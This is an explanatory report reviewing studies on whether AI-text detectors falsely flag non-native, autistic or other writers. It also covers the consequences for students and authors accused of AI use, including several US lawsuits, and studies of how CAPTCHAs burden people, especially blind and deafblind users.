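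Most of these effects were small. Stowe and colleagues treat a trait as important if it supplies more than 5% of the regression's predictive power. Learner status met that threshold and had a significant effect for only four detectors. Two of those four did no better than chance at telling machine essays from human ones, and none of the four was among the three most accurate detectors. Across all 16 detectors, the more accurate ones tended to show less bias overall, although the correlation was moderate (r = −0.49).

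Desklib, the most accurate detector, showed almost no gap between learners and others in this study but an 8-point gap in Basu and colleagues' test, even though the two teams drew on some of the same essays. The most likely reason is that they used different thresholds. Basu and colleagues kept Desklib's default, which flagged 15% of essays even by students who were not learners. Stowe and colleagues chose a threshold that balanced the two kinds of error on a sample of essays. A detector that flags almost nobody cannot flag one group much more often than another, so a school that raises the threshold may shrink the gap as well as the overall error rate.

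Language background may also interact with race. Seven detectors flagged non-White learners' essays significantly more often than other essays, while only one did so for White learners' essays. Sample size may explain part of this contrast, because a difference of the same size is harder to confirm with 1,221 essays by White learners than with 9,443 by non-White learners. Most detectors flagged Asian and Pacific Islander students more often and Black students less often, so these results do not explain why Black teenagers report more false accusations in surveys.

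Students from poorer families fared better on some detectors and worse on others. Three people who judged a smaller sample showed no significant bias towards any group, but three are too few to rule out bias, and none of them did much better than chance at the task.

Evidence on dialect is harder to interpret. In Basu and colleagues' test, Desklib flagged 80% of messages in African American English and 65% of those in Standard American English, and the other three detectors also flagged African American English more often. But the messages were tweets, which are far too short for most detectors, and the two sets came from different collections. Desklib also flagged 88% of sentences in "Gen Z" slang, compared with 59% in standard English. Among longer blog posts, however, it flagged 8% of those by teenagers and 20% of those by people in their forties. Informal or youthful writing therefore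 does not consistently raise or lower the error rate.

### The same manuscripts before and after editing

Comparisons between groups cannot easily separate the effect of a writer's language from that of everything else about the writer. *Style as a Confound* avoids this problem by comparing each document with an edited copy of itself. The editing company Wordvice supplied 135,389 documents by non-native writers, each with a version revised by a native-speaking editor. About half were academic manuscripts, and more than a third were application documents. Company policy let editors use AI tools to catch mechanical errors but forbade AI rewriting.

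The study ran 13 open detectors on both versions. The table shows the false positive rates of eight of them on documents from 2018 to 2022.

| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
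| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The range from 0% to 100% depends heavily on how the researchers set the thresholds. The detectors produce different kinds of scores, so the researchers converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1 and labeled any document above 0.5 as machine-written. A method that flags every document at that threshold might work tolerably at another. For example, GLTR flagged 99.9% of the original documents, but a higher threshold can bring its rate close to zero. The paper's tables also give inconsistent figures for some detectors. One table lists rates of 76% for RADAR and 22% for MAGE on the original documents.

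The changes after editing are more informative, because the writer and the content stayed the same. MAGE flagged less than half as many documents after editing, while Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ flagged more. Heavier editing had a larger effect. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 among the most lightly edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 among the most heavily edited fifth. But the amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation in any detector's score changes.

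The detector MAGE flagged fewer original manuscripts from 2023 to 2025 than from 2018 to 2022, even though some of the later authors probably used AI. A detector that responded mainly to machine writing should have flagged more of the later manuscripts. MAGE may have been flagging rough prose, which became less common as writers gained access to better tools.

The study has no group of native writers, so it cannot show whether detectors flag non-native writers more often. But its results complicate Liang and colleagues' explanation that non-native prose is flagged because it is predictable. If that is right, a native editor should make the prose less predictable and lower its score. Instead, editing raised the score on most detectors that measure predictability.

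One possible reason is that ChatGPT was told to enrich the vocabulary, whereas professional editors also corrected mistakes. A small vocabulary makes a text more predictable, but grammatical mistakes make it less so. A beginner who writes short, correct sentences could therefore get a very different score from a researcher who writes complex sentences with some errors, even though both are "non-native writers".

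One of the study's three authors works at Wordvice, which sells editing and so has an interest in how detectors treat edited text. The results are too mixed to do much to promote the company's services.

Polishing text with a chatbot can have a much larger effect. Du and Koga discuss a study of letters to medical journals in which detectors classed 97% to 100% of the originals as human. After ChatGPT polished the letters, the detectors flagged 75% to 85%. In 2023, similar help had sharply reduced the flags on TOEFL essays, and Liang and colleagues warned that non-native writers might need AI to avoid false suspicion. With detectors like those in the letters study, using AI would instead make flags more likely, a risk that falls on writers who turn to a chatbot for help with English.

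### Likely-autistic writers on Reddit

Some autistic students and academics have said that people like them are often falsely accused of using AI, and that their formal or repetitive style may be the reason. Chambers and Kelley tested this idea on about 60,000 Reddit posts, comparing posts from 13 forums for autistic people with posts from 12 general forums that had similar personal stories and requests for advice. They used only one post per person and excluded from the general group anyone who had posted in the autism forums.

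A detector that OpenAI released in 2019 flagged 1.9% of posts by likely-autistic writers and 1.5% of posts by other writers. Posts in the autism forums were shorter on average, which could have produced the difference, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on 33,216 posts cut to exactly 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%, a difference of about five flags per 1,000 posts. After the researchers adjusted for other features of the text, the odds of a flag were 50% higher for the likely-autistic group.

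Some people in the autism forums are not autistic, and some in the general forums are. Chambers and Kelley suggest that this mixing makes the measured gap smaller than the true one. That would follow if mixing were the only problem, but the forums also differ in topic and perhaps in their users' age and background, which could make the measured gap too large or too small. The posts date from 2010 to 2024, so some of the later ones may contain AI-generated text.

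The result is also limited by the detector, which OpenAI built to recognise GPT-2, so it cannot be assumed to apply to Turnitin or current versions of GPTZero. However, old detectors may still be in use under new names. Chambers and Kelley tried a free detection website and got the same scores, to two decimal places, as from OpenAI's detector, so the site may have been running the 2019 model.

In the study, perplexity and variation in sentence length were about the same or slightly higher in the likely-autistic group's posts than in the other group's. This does not support the usual explanation that autistic writers are flagged more often because their prose is formulaic, since formulaic prose should score lower on both measures.

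### Genre and the conditions of writing

Some errors may depend more on the type of text than on the writer. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* cites a 2023 study in which literature reviews were especially prone to false positives, perhaps because they are formal and follow a pattern. Another study found false positive rates of up to 8% for some types of medical journal. A detector might therefore flag a scholar's literature review but not the same person's emails.

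Comparing genres across studies is risky, though, because the teams may have used different versions of a detector or interpreted its output differently. OpenAI's 2019 detector flagged under 2% of the Reddit posts, while the same kind of detector (listed as RoBERTa in the table above) flagged 93% of Wordvice's academic documents. Genre may account for only part of that difference, since an open detector of this kind also flagged most blog posts in Jabarian and Imas's test, and blog posts are fairly casual too.

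In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) asks how much the conditions of writing affect a detector's score. Human work could look more like a model's when a strict brief limits the writer's choice of words, an editor's rules standardise the structure, or a website's template fixes the layout. Kirichenko reviewed 73 papers on detection and found none that measured this effect while keeping the origin of the text the same.

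Kirichenko had models from four families write Russian texts for 45 tasks. Each task came in three versions, ranging from a neutral technical brief to one that told the model to avoid typical features of machine text. Four scoring methods then rated the texts, and the version of the task changed the scores of all four. Three methods rated the texts as less machine-like, while the fourth, a language model acting as judge, rated them as more machine-like.

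The experiment is only indirect evidence about people, because its main comparison involves machine-written texts, and a model following an instruction to avoid machine-like features is in a different position from an employee filling in a template. It does show that the wording of a task can change a score even when the author stays the same, and that what counts as looking like a machine depends on the scoring method.

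Layout mattered as well. When Kirichenko removed the emphasis marks but left the words unchanged, the software separated headings from body text in a different place. The verdict then changed from a confident "machine" to "human" in every model the test applied to.

The study also found a weakness in its own collection of texts, which other collections may share. A document's source alone was usually enough to separate the human texts from the machine texts perfectly. A detector trained on such a collection might flag a person whose writing resembled a source of machine texts.

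### What is known about the cause

Liang and colleagues' explanation is strongest for the detectors they tested. Many of these scored text on how predictable it was, the flagged essays were more predictable, and changing the vocabulary changed the verdicts.

Predictability does not seem to explain all of the differences found in later studies. Stowe and colleagues' regression controlled for an essay's length and perplexity, and ten detectors still made more mistakes on learners' essays. The adjustment is imperfect, because the perplexity scores came from a single language model and a detector may respond to patterns those scores miss. But if predictability and length explained everything, the differences should have nearly disappeared. Among the Reddit posts cut to 300 words, perplexity did not predict which ones were flagged.

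Training data could explain some of the remaining gap. A classifier trained on few learners' essays labelled "human" might misclassify such writing as machine-written. The results from ETS fit this idea, since its researchers trained detectors on essays from the population they wanted to judge. But those detectors also differed from the weaker ones in design, threshold and subject matter. None of these studies trained the same detector with and without learners' essays and compared the errors, which would test the idea directly.

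The effect of writing conditions on human authors is the least understood. Many learners first write long English texts for exams, and preparation courses often teach them a fixed structure and stock phrases. The TOEFL essays in the 2023 study were written in a second language and for an exam, while the eighth-graders were younger and had different tasks. To separate the two influences, researchers could ask native and non-native writers of similar age to write one essay freely and another to a strict exam formula. Without such an experiment, nobody can say how much of the 61% came from the writers' English and how much from the way people write for the TOEFL.

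## What happens to people accused of using AI?

Most accusations start when someone trusts a detector's score or their own suspicion, and the accused then has to show they wrote the text. In the cases below, universities took between three weeks and about six months to reach a decision. Lawsuits take much longer, and American courts have so far ruled mostly on procedure, not on who wrote the text.

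### From flag to decision

A University of Melbourne student received an email alleging misconduct with generative AI four months after handing in an essay. The evidence was some inconsistent referencing and a Turnitin report that attributed more than half of the essay to AI. At a five-minute Zoom hearing, the student had to answer one question, which was why the writing might have come up as AI-generated. The university dropped the allegation the following week. *The Algorithm on Trial*, an investigation by the university's student magazine, Farrago, reported the case.

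Melbourne's policy is that a Turnitin report alone cannot justify an allegation, and staff must consider other evidence first. The student union's advocacy service told Farrago that many allegations in 2023 rested on the score alone, but that staff training and reforms in 2025 had improved matters. One tutor said that a proper analysis of whether AI wrote an essay takes about two hours, but the university pays for only 30 minutes per essay.

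The accused student usually has to produce evidence too. Melbourne asks many students for drafts, notes and editing histories, and questions them about their work. In *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, Bergin (2025) reported for the Australian broadcaster ABC that integrity officers at Australian Catholic University (ACU) went further and asked students for their internet search histories. One paramedic student sent dozens of pages to answer a report that highlighted 84% of an essay as AI-written. When the student asked the university for more evidence, it sent back the same essay without the highlighting. ACU says it no longer asks for such material.

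An accusation can harm a student before the university decides the case. ACU took six months to clear Madeleine, a final-year nursing student. During that time she was applying for graduate jobs, and her transcript read "results withheld". She believes the incomplete transcript is part of the reason she did not get one. Only the employers could confirm this, but a delay at that point in the year could plausibly do lasting harm.

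Penalties for those found responsible vary widely. Australian Catholic University's *General Academic Integrity matters* lists compulsory training, lower marks and a zero for the whole unit. In extremely serious cases, the university can exclude students for up to two semesters, cancel their enrolment or revoke a degree.

### Orion Newby and Adelphi University

Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay on 7 November 2024. A tutor from the university's support programme had helped him with it. Ten days later his professor, Micah Oelze, gave the essay a zero, then reported him for misconduct because Turnitin had scored it as 100% AI-generated. Newby denied using AI and sent the university results from two other detectors, which both put the chance of AI authorship at 0%.

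Adelphi's academic integrity officer found Newby responsible on 3 December and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The next day Oelze wrote in an email to Newby that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, but that the system seemed to treat students as responsible by default unless they contested the claim again. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal two days later. According to Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026), a second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion. Newby's parents hired a lawyer when they learned of that risk.

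On 28 January 2026, in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, a New York trial court (the Supreme Court, Nassau County) annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. The judge, Randy Sue Marber, held that Oelze's email undermined the accusation on which the whole case rested. She also faulted Adelphi's procedure because the university had not let Newby bring an adviser of his choice, had failed to consider the two other detector results, and had let one person decide both the case and the appeal.

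Marber did not decide who wrote the essay, so CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* overstated the ruling when it reported that the court had found Newby did not use AI. Part of the dispute was about what counts as AI. According to Oelze's report, Newby said he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, and the formal accusation was that he had used it to generate text. The two detector results in his favour do not prove that he wrote the essay himself, because detectors also miss AI text.

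The judgment came more than 14 months after the zero. Newby had also asked for repayment of his tuition and fees, which the court did not grant.

### The Yale suit

In 2024 Thierry Rignol, a French entrepreneur on Yale's executive MBA programme, took a four-hour exam that allowed notes but not the internet. He submitted 30 pages, while almost all of his classmates wrote fewer than 20, and a teaching assistant flagged his exam for its length. According to Libertarian Guide's *No Preliminary Injunction for Yale MBA Student Suing Over Discipline*, which reprints much of the court's account, a professor then ran some of his answers through GPTZero, which rated them as likely AI. The professor also found that at least one answer overlapped substantially with ChatGPT's answers to simple prompts. That overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how closely honest answers to the same question resemble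 ChatGPT's.

Yale then asked Rignol several times for the Word file behind his PDF. He provided no file before his hearing on 8 November, where he explained that he had written the exam in Apple Pages, not Word. He sent the Pages file an hour later. The committee asked him to come back with his laptop, and he proposed returning the following week, according to eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026). That evening, before ruling on whether he had used AI, the committee suspended him for a year for "not being forthcoming".

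Rignol appealed, and a deputy dean asked the committee to consider the original accusation as well. The committee concluded that he had used AI and gave him an F, according to Poets&Quants for Execs' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student's AI-Linked Suspension*. Rignol, who denies using AI, sued in February 2025, claiming among other things that Yale discriminated against him as a non-native English speaker and that administrators pressed him to confess falsely.

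In May 2025 a federal judge, Sarah Russell, refused to order Yale to take Rignol back while the case continued. She held that he had not shown "irreparable harm", meaning harm that money could not make up for later. She noted that he was a financially successful professional who had not named any specific opportunity he would lose because of the suspension. An undergraduate looking for a first job might have a stronger argument on that point.

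Russell has not ruled on who wrote the exam. In November 2025 she paused the exchange of evidence while she considered Yale's request to dismiss the suit (Steele, 2025, *Yale Wins Discovery Pause In Student's AI Cheating Suit*). By August 2026 the complaint was in its third amended version, with 13 counts, and the case was still far from trial. Rignol's suspension was due to end in autumn 2025, so even if he wins, the ruling will come too late to spare him from it.

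### The Michigan suit

A University of Michigan student sued the university on 9 February 2026, after instructors accused her of using AI to write papers for a great books course. She has anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and argues that her instructors mistook the effects of these conditions on her writing for signs of AI. The university put her on disciplinary probation and made her write a 1,000-word reflective essay. Her transcript shows "No record" for the course, according to WDIV's *University of Michigan sued by student accused of using AI* (2026). The Independent's *University of Michigan student accused of using AI for college papers sues* reports her claim that the dispute blocked her from graduating.

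Her complaint alleges that the accusation rested on the instructor's judgment and a comparison, and it does not name a commercial detector, according to GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026). The instructor allegedly gave an AI the student's own outline and treated the similarity between its essay and hers as proof that she had used AI. If so, this was a poor test, because two writers who follow the same outline will make the same points in the same order.

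The court has not ruled on the student's disability claims or on who wrote the papers. GradPilot reports that the court refused an injunction in May 2026 and that the university's request to dismiss the case was still pending. Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reports that Judge Laurie Michelson ruled on 28 July that the student could not sue under a pseudonym. The student had argued that being publicly linked to alleged cheating could harm her future career as a physician, but Michelson said courts do not accept this as grounds for anonymity.

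Russell had turned down the same request from Rignol. A student who goes to federal court to contest an accusation may therefore have to be named in the public record, where employers can find the accusation whatever the outcome.

### What a win or loss in court means

GradPilot, which sells essay help to students and so has an interest in the subject, lists six American lawsuits over accusations of AI use. The table combines its list with the other reports.

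| Case | Ruling so far | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Newby v. Adelphi University | Finding annulled | Decided, January 2026 |
| Rignol v. Yale University | Injunction and anonymity refused | Pending, August 2026 |
| Doe v. University of Michigan | Injunction and anonymity refused | Pending, July 2026 |
| Yang v. University of Minnesota | Expulsion upheld on state appeal | Wider challenge continuing, July 2026 |
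| Harris v. Hingham (a high school case) | Request to raise a grade and erase a detention refused | No final outcome reported |
| Kato v. Palo Alto school district | None | Filed May 2026 |

None of these courts has held that using a detector is unlawful in itself. American judges give universities wide discretion over discipline. In Newby's case, for example, the court asked whether Adelphi had a rational basis for its decision and substantially followed its own rules. Under that test, a student who used AI can win if the university didn't follow its rules, and a careful university can win even if it wrongly punished a student who wrote every word.

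The Minnesota case shows what evidence an institution can offer besides a detector score. In 2025 the university expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics, over an exam on which it had banned AI. He denies using it. Four faculty members compared his answers with two other samples of his writing and judged that the answers were not in his voice. The Cheat Sheet, a newsletter that favours stricter enforcement, treats this comparison as strong evidence in *Student Says He Was Expelled Over False Accusation of AI Use*. The comparison does give examiners evidence specific to Yang, which a general detector cannot. But two samples are few, and people may write differently in an exam.

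Most disputes never reach a judge. William Quarterman, a student at the University of California, Davis, cleared himself in 2023 with the edit history of his document after GPTZero flagged his work. Universities keep such cases confidential, so public cases probably over-represent students with a lawyer, a willing journalist or an unusually good defence.

### How many people face false accusations?

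*The Dawn of the AI Era* (Madden, Calvin and colleagues, 2024) reports the most widely quoted figures, which come from a survey of American teenagers by the non-profit Common Sense Media. About 10% of the teenagers said that someone had wrongly identified their work as AI-generated. *Black Students Are More Likely to Be Falsely Accused of Using AI* (Klein, 2024) gives the share as 20% among Black teenagers, 10% among Latino teenagers and 7% among white teenagers.

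These are the teenagers' own reports, and nobody checked who wrote the assignments. Some may have used AI and denied it, and others may have been wrongly flagged without hearing about it. The sample was 1,045 people aged 13 to 18, according to Computing's *Black students more likely to be accused of using AI at school*. If one in seven was Black, 20% of the Black teenagers would be about 30 people, with a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points. A gap between Black and white teenagers would remain even at the bottom of that range.

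The cause of the gap is unknown. The survey report suggests that flaws in detection software may be partly responsible, but most of the detectors in Stowe and colleagues' test flagged Black students less often than others. Teachers might be quicker to suspect Black students, or to act on a flag against them. Schools with many Black students might also run detectors more often. A survey of flags alone cannot separate these explanations. Researchers would also need to know which essays teachers chose to check, what the software returned and whom the teachers then accused.

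University records could give a firmer count, but few are public. Bergin's report describes internal documents that show nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases at ACU in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. ACU called these figures "substantially overstated" but didn't give its own. It said it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, which would be about 1,500 in one year if the 6,000 figure were right.

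Some of the students whose cases were dismissed may have used AI, because ACU says it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. The dismissed cases therefore can't all be counted as false positives. However, emails and documents that the ABC obtained suggest that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone. An upheld case doesn't prove that the student cheated, either. The paramedic student said that people facing the cost of repeating a unit just do what the university wants.

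The figures are also hard to reconcile. ACU says that about half of its confirmed breaches in 2024 involved AI. If 90 of every 100 referrals concerned AI, and ACU dismissed 25 and confirmed 75, then about 37 of the confirmed breaches would not have involved AI, but there were only 10 such referrals. So either the 90% is too high, or a large share of the AI cases ended in an outcome between a dismissal and a confirmed breach, which the university's rules allow.

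### Accusations in publishing

Authors have no equivalent of a university appeal, and they can lose a large contract on suspicion. In July 2026 Jerry Falade, a doctoral student at Southern Methodist University in Texas, lost a book deal reportedly worth more than $2 million after allegations that AI had written parts of the manuscript. He says he is innocent. KERA News' *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million after allegations* (2026) reports that his agent, Marc Gerald, said Falade gave conflicting answers about AI after an editor raised concerns during the sale.

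Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) quotes an email in which Falade's agents told publishers that they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved from origin to completion". The agents did not say that AI wrote the book. Falade told the Wall Street Journal that he had used AI for research but not for the writing. The public evidence does not settle who is right. An honest author who kept no drafts could also fail the agents' standard, though conflicting answers would worry any publisher.

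In March 2026, Hachette withdrew *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, after the New York Times showed it what the newspaper considered evidence of AI use. Ballard denies using AI herself and says that an acquaintance who worked on an earlier version of the book did. If she is right, a detector that flagged the text may have been correct, but readers who concluded that she had used AI were wrong. She told the newspaper that her mental health was "at an all time low", according to the University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026).

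Some accusations rest on evidence that anyone can check, such as a cited source that does not exist. Northeastern University's *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026) reports that in May 2026 readers found citations in Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth* that a chatbot had invented. Readers have no comparable way to check whether a person wrote a paragraph.

Less is known about freelancers. Editors now run submissions through detectors, and some writers say they have been falsely accused (Johnston, 2026, *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*). The evidence on how much paid work they have lost is anecdotal. An editor can reject an article without giving a reason, so some writers may never learn that a detector influenced the decision.

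### Anxiety and self-protection

University of Technology Sydney's *Students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* (2026) describes a survey of 771 students at two Australian universities, 22 of whom said they had faced a misconduct investigation. These 22 filled in a standard type of questionnaire about their depression, anxiety and stress during the investigation. More than half reported anxiety as high as that of the most anxious 2% of the general population, and half reported severe depression. Only three scored in the normal range on all three measures.

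The researchers are confident that the allegations were the most likely cause of the high anxiety scores, which were far above those of more than 1,000 students in an earlier study who had not faced an investigation. But only 22 people took part, they were recalling how they had felt, and nobody had measured their anxiety beforehand. The survey also covered every kind of misconduct and did not separate the innocent from the guilty. It therefore provides little evidence about false accusations of AI use, though it gives no reason to think that innocence protects a student from distress.

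Long investigations made things worse for students. One waited about six weeks and had to move back home because anxiety left them unable to function. A six-month wait, like Madeleine's at ACU, could be considerably harder, especially for someone who knows the accusation is false. Students also felt worse when they saw the process as punitive, though some said it had taught them how to cite properly.

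There is only anecdotal evidence on how people change their behaviour to avoid accusations. Some writers say they make their prose rougher on purpose, and some students record their screens while they work, but no survey has measured how common either habit is. Writers do have an incentive to roughen their prose, since the Melbourne tutor observed that small inconsistencies make writing look human, and careful writers try to remove them. Some assignments leave little room to vary the wording. After an accusation over a clinical assignment, one ACU student asked online, "how am I meant to write someone's heart rate in a different way?"

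### Why institutions still look for AI use

Universities and schools have good reason to worry about cheating. In a 2026 survey of Americans aged 13 to 17, 70% said they used AI for schoolwork, according to Common Sense Media's *AI in education*. Of those, 63%, or about 44% of all the teenagers surveyed, used it to get answers instead of working them out. A quarter said they take an AI's answer as it is.

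Turnitin, a company that sells AI detection, estimates that more than half of assignments at Australian universities involve AI. CQUniversity's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* cautions that this is not a rate of cheating, because many students may have used AI openly and within the rules.

Undetected cheating harms honest students. A student who obeys a ban on AI spends more hours on an essay and may still get a lower mark than a classmate who ignores it. Where marks decide scholarships, places on a course or class rank, students who cheat can displace those who don't. If enough people get away with cheating, others have less reason to keep following the rules, and employers have less reason to trust anyone's degree. In nursing or paramedic training, a student who passes without learning the material could later harm a patient.

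These costs are harder to see than those of a wrongful accusation. A falsely accused student knows it and can tell a journalist, while a student who narrowly misses a scholarship cannot tell whether a rival's essay came from a chatbot. News coverage therefore gives a lopsided picture of the two harms. None of the surveys or university records above measures what honest students lose to undetected AI use.

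More accusations do not necessarily protect honest students. The Melbourne tutor described backlogs of several months because staff had so many suspected cases, and ACU blamed high volumes and staff shortages when a student complained about a ten-week wait. Each weak referral makes innocent students wait longer and takes staff time away from cases with better evidence.

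## Whom do CAPTCHAs turn away?

Most people lose only a few seconds to a CAPTCHA. In a 13-month test at an American university, 0.2% of sessions ended in failure. But blind people, who depend on audio versions, solved only about 43% of the standard ones in studies from 2009 and 2020. People who are both deaf and blind may get no puzzle they can attempt.

### How a CAPTCHA decides

The oldest kind of CAPTCHA shows a picture of warped letters and compares what the visitor types with the stored answer. In image puzzles, the visitor clicks every picture that contains, for example, a bus. Audio puzzles play letters, digits or words over background noise, and the visitor types what they hear. In other puzzles, the visitor slides a jigsaw piece into place or turns an object upright, and some of these also check whether the timing looks automated.

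Many sites score the visitor first and show a puzzle only if the score is poor. Google's reCAPTCHA v2 starts with a box marked "I'm not a robot". When the visitor clicks it, Google analyses the browser and the visitor's behaviour, then either lets the person through or shows an image puzzle. The later v3 returns only a score. For *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) inspected 200 of the most visited websites and found reCAPTCHA on 68 of them and no other type on more than 14.

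The score depends partly on things that have little to do with being human. *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) cites research from 2016 which found that Google relied mainly on its own tracking cookies, the small files that let it recognise a browser. A person who deletes cookies or browses in private mode may therefore get more puzzles. W3C reported in a 2021 draft of its note on CAPTCHAs that many people who navigate by keyboard, as blind people often do, also got more puzzles.

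### Failed attempts, abandoned pages and blocks

People who fail a CAPTCHA puzzle usually get another one, which takes more time. Some give up and leave the page, and others cannot pass however often they try. A single "success rate" may not distinguish between these outcomes.

*How Good are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* (Bursztein, Bethard and colleagues, 2010) gives a formula for the time a person needs to pass a CAPTCHA, including failed attempts. If each puzzle takes t seconds and the person solves a share a of them, the expected time is t ÷ a. Google's audio puzzles of that period took 35 seconds each, and people solved about 35% of them, so passing would take about 100 seconds.

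The formula assumes that everyone has the same chance of passing at every attempt. Suppose instead that half of all visitors always pass a 30-second puzzle and the other half never do. The average success rate is 50%, so the formula predicts a wait of one minute, but half the visitors get through in 30 seconds and the rest never get in.

Abandonment is the hardest of the three to count. A site's records show that a puzzle was left unsolved but not whether a person or a bot left it, so an operator could easily count a lost customer as a blocked attack.

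### What the main user studies found

Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues paid 1,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to solve ten CAPTCHAs each. Half knew the study was about CAPTCHAs, and the other half thought they were testing forms for creating accounts. Another 400 people completed a follow-up study on abandonment. The table gives average times and success rates, with ranges that cover different settings and versions.

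| Puzzle | Average time | Solved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA, checkbox only | 3.1–4.9 seconds | Not measured |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 seconds | 50–84% (agreement) |
| reCAPTCHA, images | 15–26 seconds | 81% |
| hCaptcha, images | 18–32 seconds | 71–81% |
| Arkose, rotating or choosing an object | 18–42 seconds | Not available |
| Geetest, slider | 28–30 seconds | Not available |

The paper also lists an "accuracy" of 71–85% for the checkbox, which matches the share of people who got no image puzzle, so the other 15–29% had not failed any test of skill. For distorted text, the researchers measured agreement among people who saw the same puzzle. Ignoring capitalization raised agreement to 73–93%, so many of the apparent errors were only differences in capitalization.

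These figures leave out the people with the most trouble, because participants had to solve every puzzle to finish and the researchers dropped the 50 slowest times for each type of puzzle. Solving also took 27% longer on average for people who thought they were creating accounts than for those who knew they were there to solve CAPTCHAs.

In the abandonment study, 574 people started and 174 (30%) quit. The rate ranged from 18% to 45%, depending on the pay and on whether people thought they were creating accounts. The rate on a real website would probably differ. These workers were offered a dollar or two at most to solve ten puzzles, so they had little to lose by quitting. Someone who wants a concert ticket faces only one or two puzzles and has a reason to persist.

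Searles, Prapty and Tsudik tested reCAPTCHA v2 on real users. For about 13 months in 2022 and 2023, they added it, on its easy setting, to the pages where people at the University of California, Irvine, created computing accounts or reset their passwords. The 3,625 identified users did not know about the study. They had to log in to the university network first, so the researchers could be confident that these users were human.

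Google's dashboard recorded 9,538 sessions, and in 80% of them the checkbox was enough. In the rest, people failed 7% of their attempts at image puzzles, but only 19 sessions (1% of those with a puzzle) ended in failure. The checkbox took 1.9 seconds on average and the image puzzles about 10.

Searles, Prapty and Tsudik estimated that first-year students got an image puzzle in 38% of their sessions and final-year students in 13%. Google does not reveal which sessions included images, so the researchers assumed that the slowest fifth did. The gap may exist because students who had used the site before looked more familiar to Google, but the study cannot confirm this.

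Most of the Irvine students were also young and used to computers, which probably made the CAPTCHAs easier for them. The study did not record disabilities, and it could not measure how often people give up, because the students needed the account and had to keep trying.

### The 819 million hours

*Dazed & Confused* is best known for its estimate that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA. Its introduction attributes all of these hours to v2, but the calculation further on combines two versions:

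- Version 1 (distorted text): 100 million puzzles a day for 5 years, at 9.8 seconds each, gives 497 million hours.
- Version 2: 100 million sessions a day for 9 years, at 3.53 seconds each, gives 322 million hours.

The 100 million figure comes from a 2010 page on the reCAPTCHA website, and the calculation assumes it stayed the same until 2023. The paper describes it as the number of daily users in one place and the number of daily puzzles in another. The total is proportional to this figure, so if the true average was 200 million, the total would be 1.6 billion hours. The researchers asked Google for data that could have resolved the uncertainty, but its lawyers refused.

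The 3.53-second average at Irvine includes both checkbox and image sessions. On first attempts at creating an account, Mechanical Turk workers took about 2.5 times as long as Irvine's students. At that pace, version 2 alone would account for about 800 million hours.

Searles, Prapty and Tsudik call their estimate a lower bound. That is plausible, since reCAPTCHA's traffic has probably grown since 2010 and most users are slower than computing students, but it is not certain, because the 2010 figure might include bots. Nearly all of the total is delay for people who passed, so it is little help in estimating how many people CAPTCHAs turn away.

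### Blind and deafblind users

Blind people usually browse the web with a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud or sends it to a braille display. Screen readers cannot read distorted letters in an image, so many sites also offer an audio puzzle.

Bigham and Cavender (2009), in *Evaluating Existing Audio CAPTCHAs and an Interface Optimized for Non-Visual Use*, tested audio puzzles from ten websites on 89 blind and 73 sighted people. Blind participants solved 43% on the first try and took 51 seconds on average. Sighted participants did no better on audio, at 39%, but they could use visual puzzles, which blind people cannot, and they solved nearly 80% of those in about 10 seconds each.

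Further attempts rarely helped, and many puzzles remained unsolved after three tries. This is consistent with some people being unable to pass at all, and the t ÷ a formula is too optimistic for them. Marketplace's *Why blind internet users are angry with Google, CAPTCHA* (2013) quotes a user who listened to one puzzle about 30 times and never passed.

Audio CAPTCHAs were hard for blind users partly because of the page's controls. Users had to start the audio and then move to the answer box, while the screen reader talked over the recording. Bigham and Cavender put the playback controls inside the answer box, so users could pause or rewind with a single key. With the same puzzles, first-try success rose from 43% to 69%. A site could adopt this change without making the puzzle any easier for software.

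Eleven years later, Fanelle, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Blind and Human*, got almost the same result for a standard audio puzzle that they built themselves. Their 67 visually impaired participants, mostly from the United States and India, solved 43% of these puzzles and took 54 seconds on average. They did much better on four new designs, solving 89% of puzzles that asked for a running sum, 87% of those that asked how often a character occurred, 76% of those that added two-second pauses between the characters of a standard puzzle, and 70% of those that asked them to count sounds, such as those of birds. The new designs also had a one-second pause at the start, which the standard one lacked, so the comparison slightly favours them.

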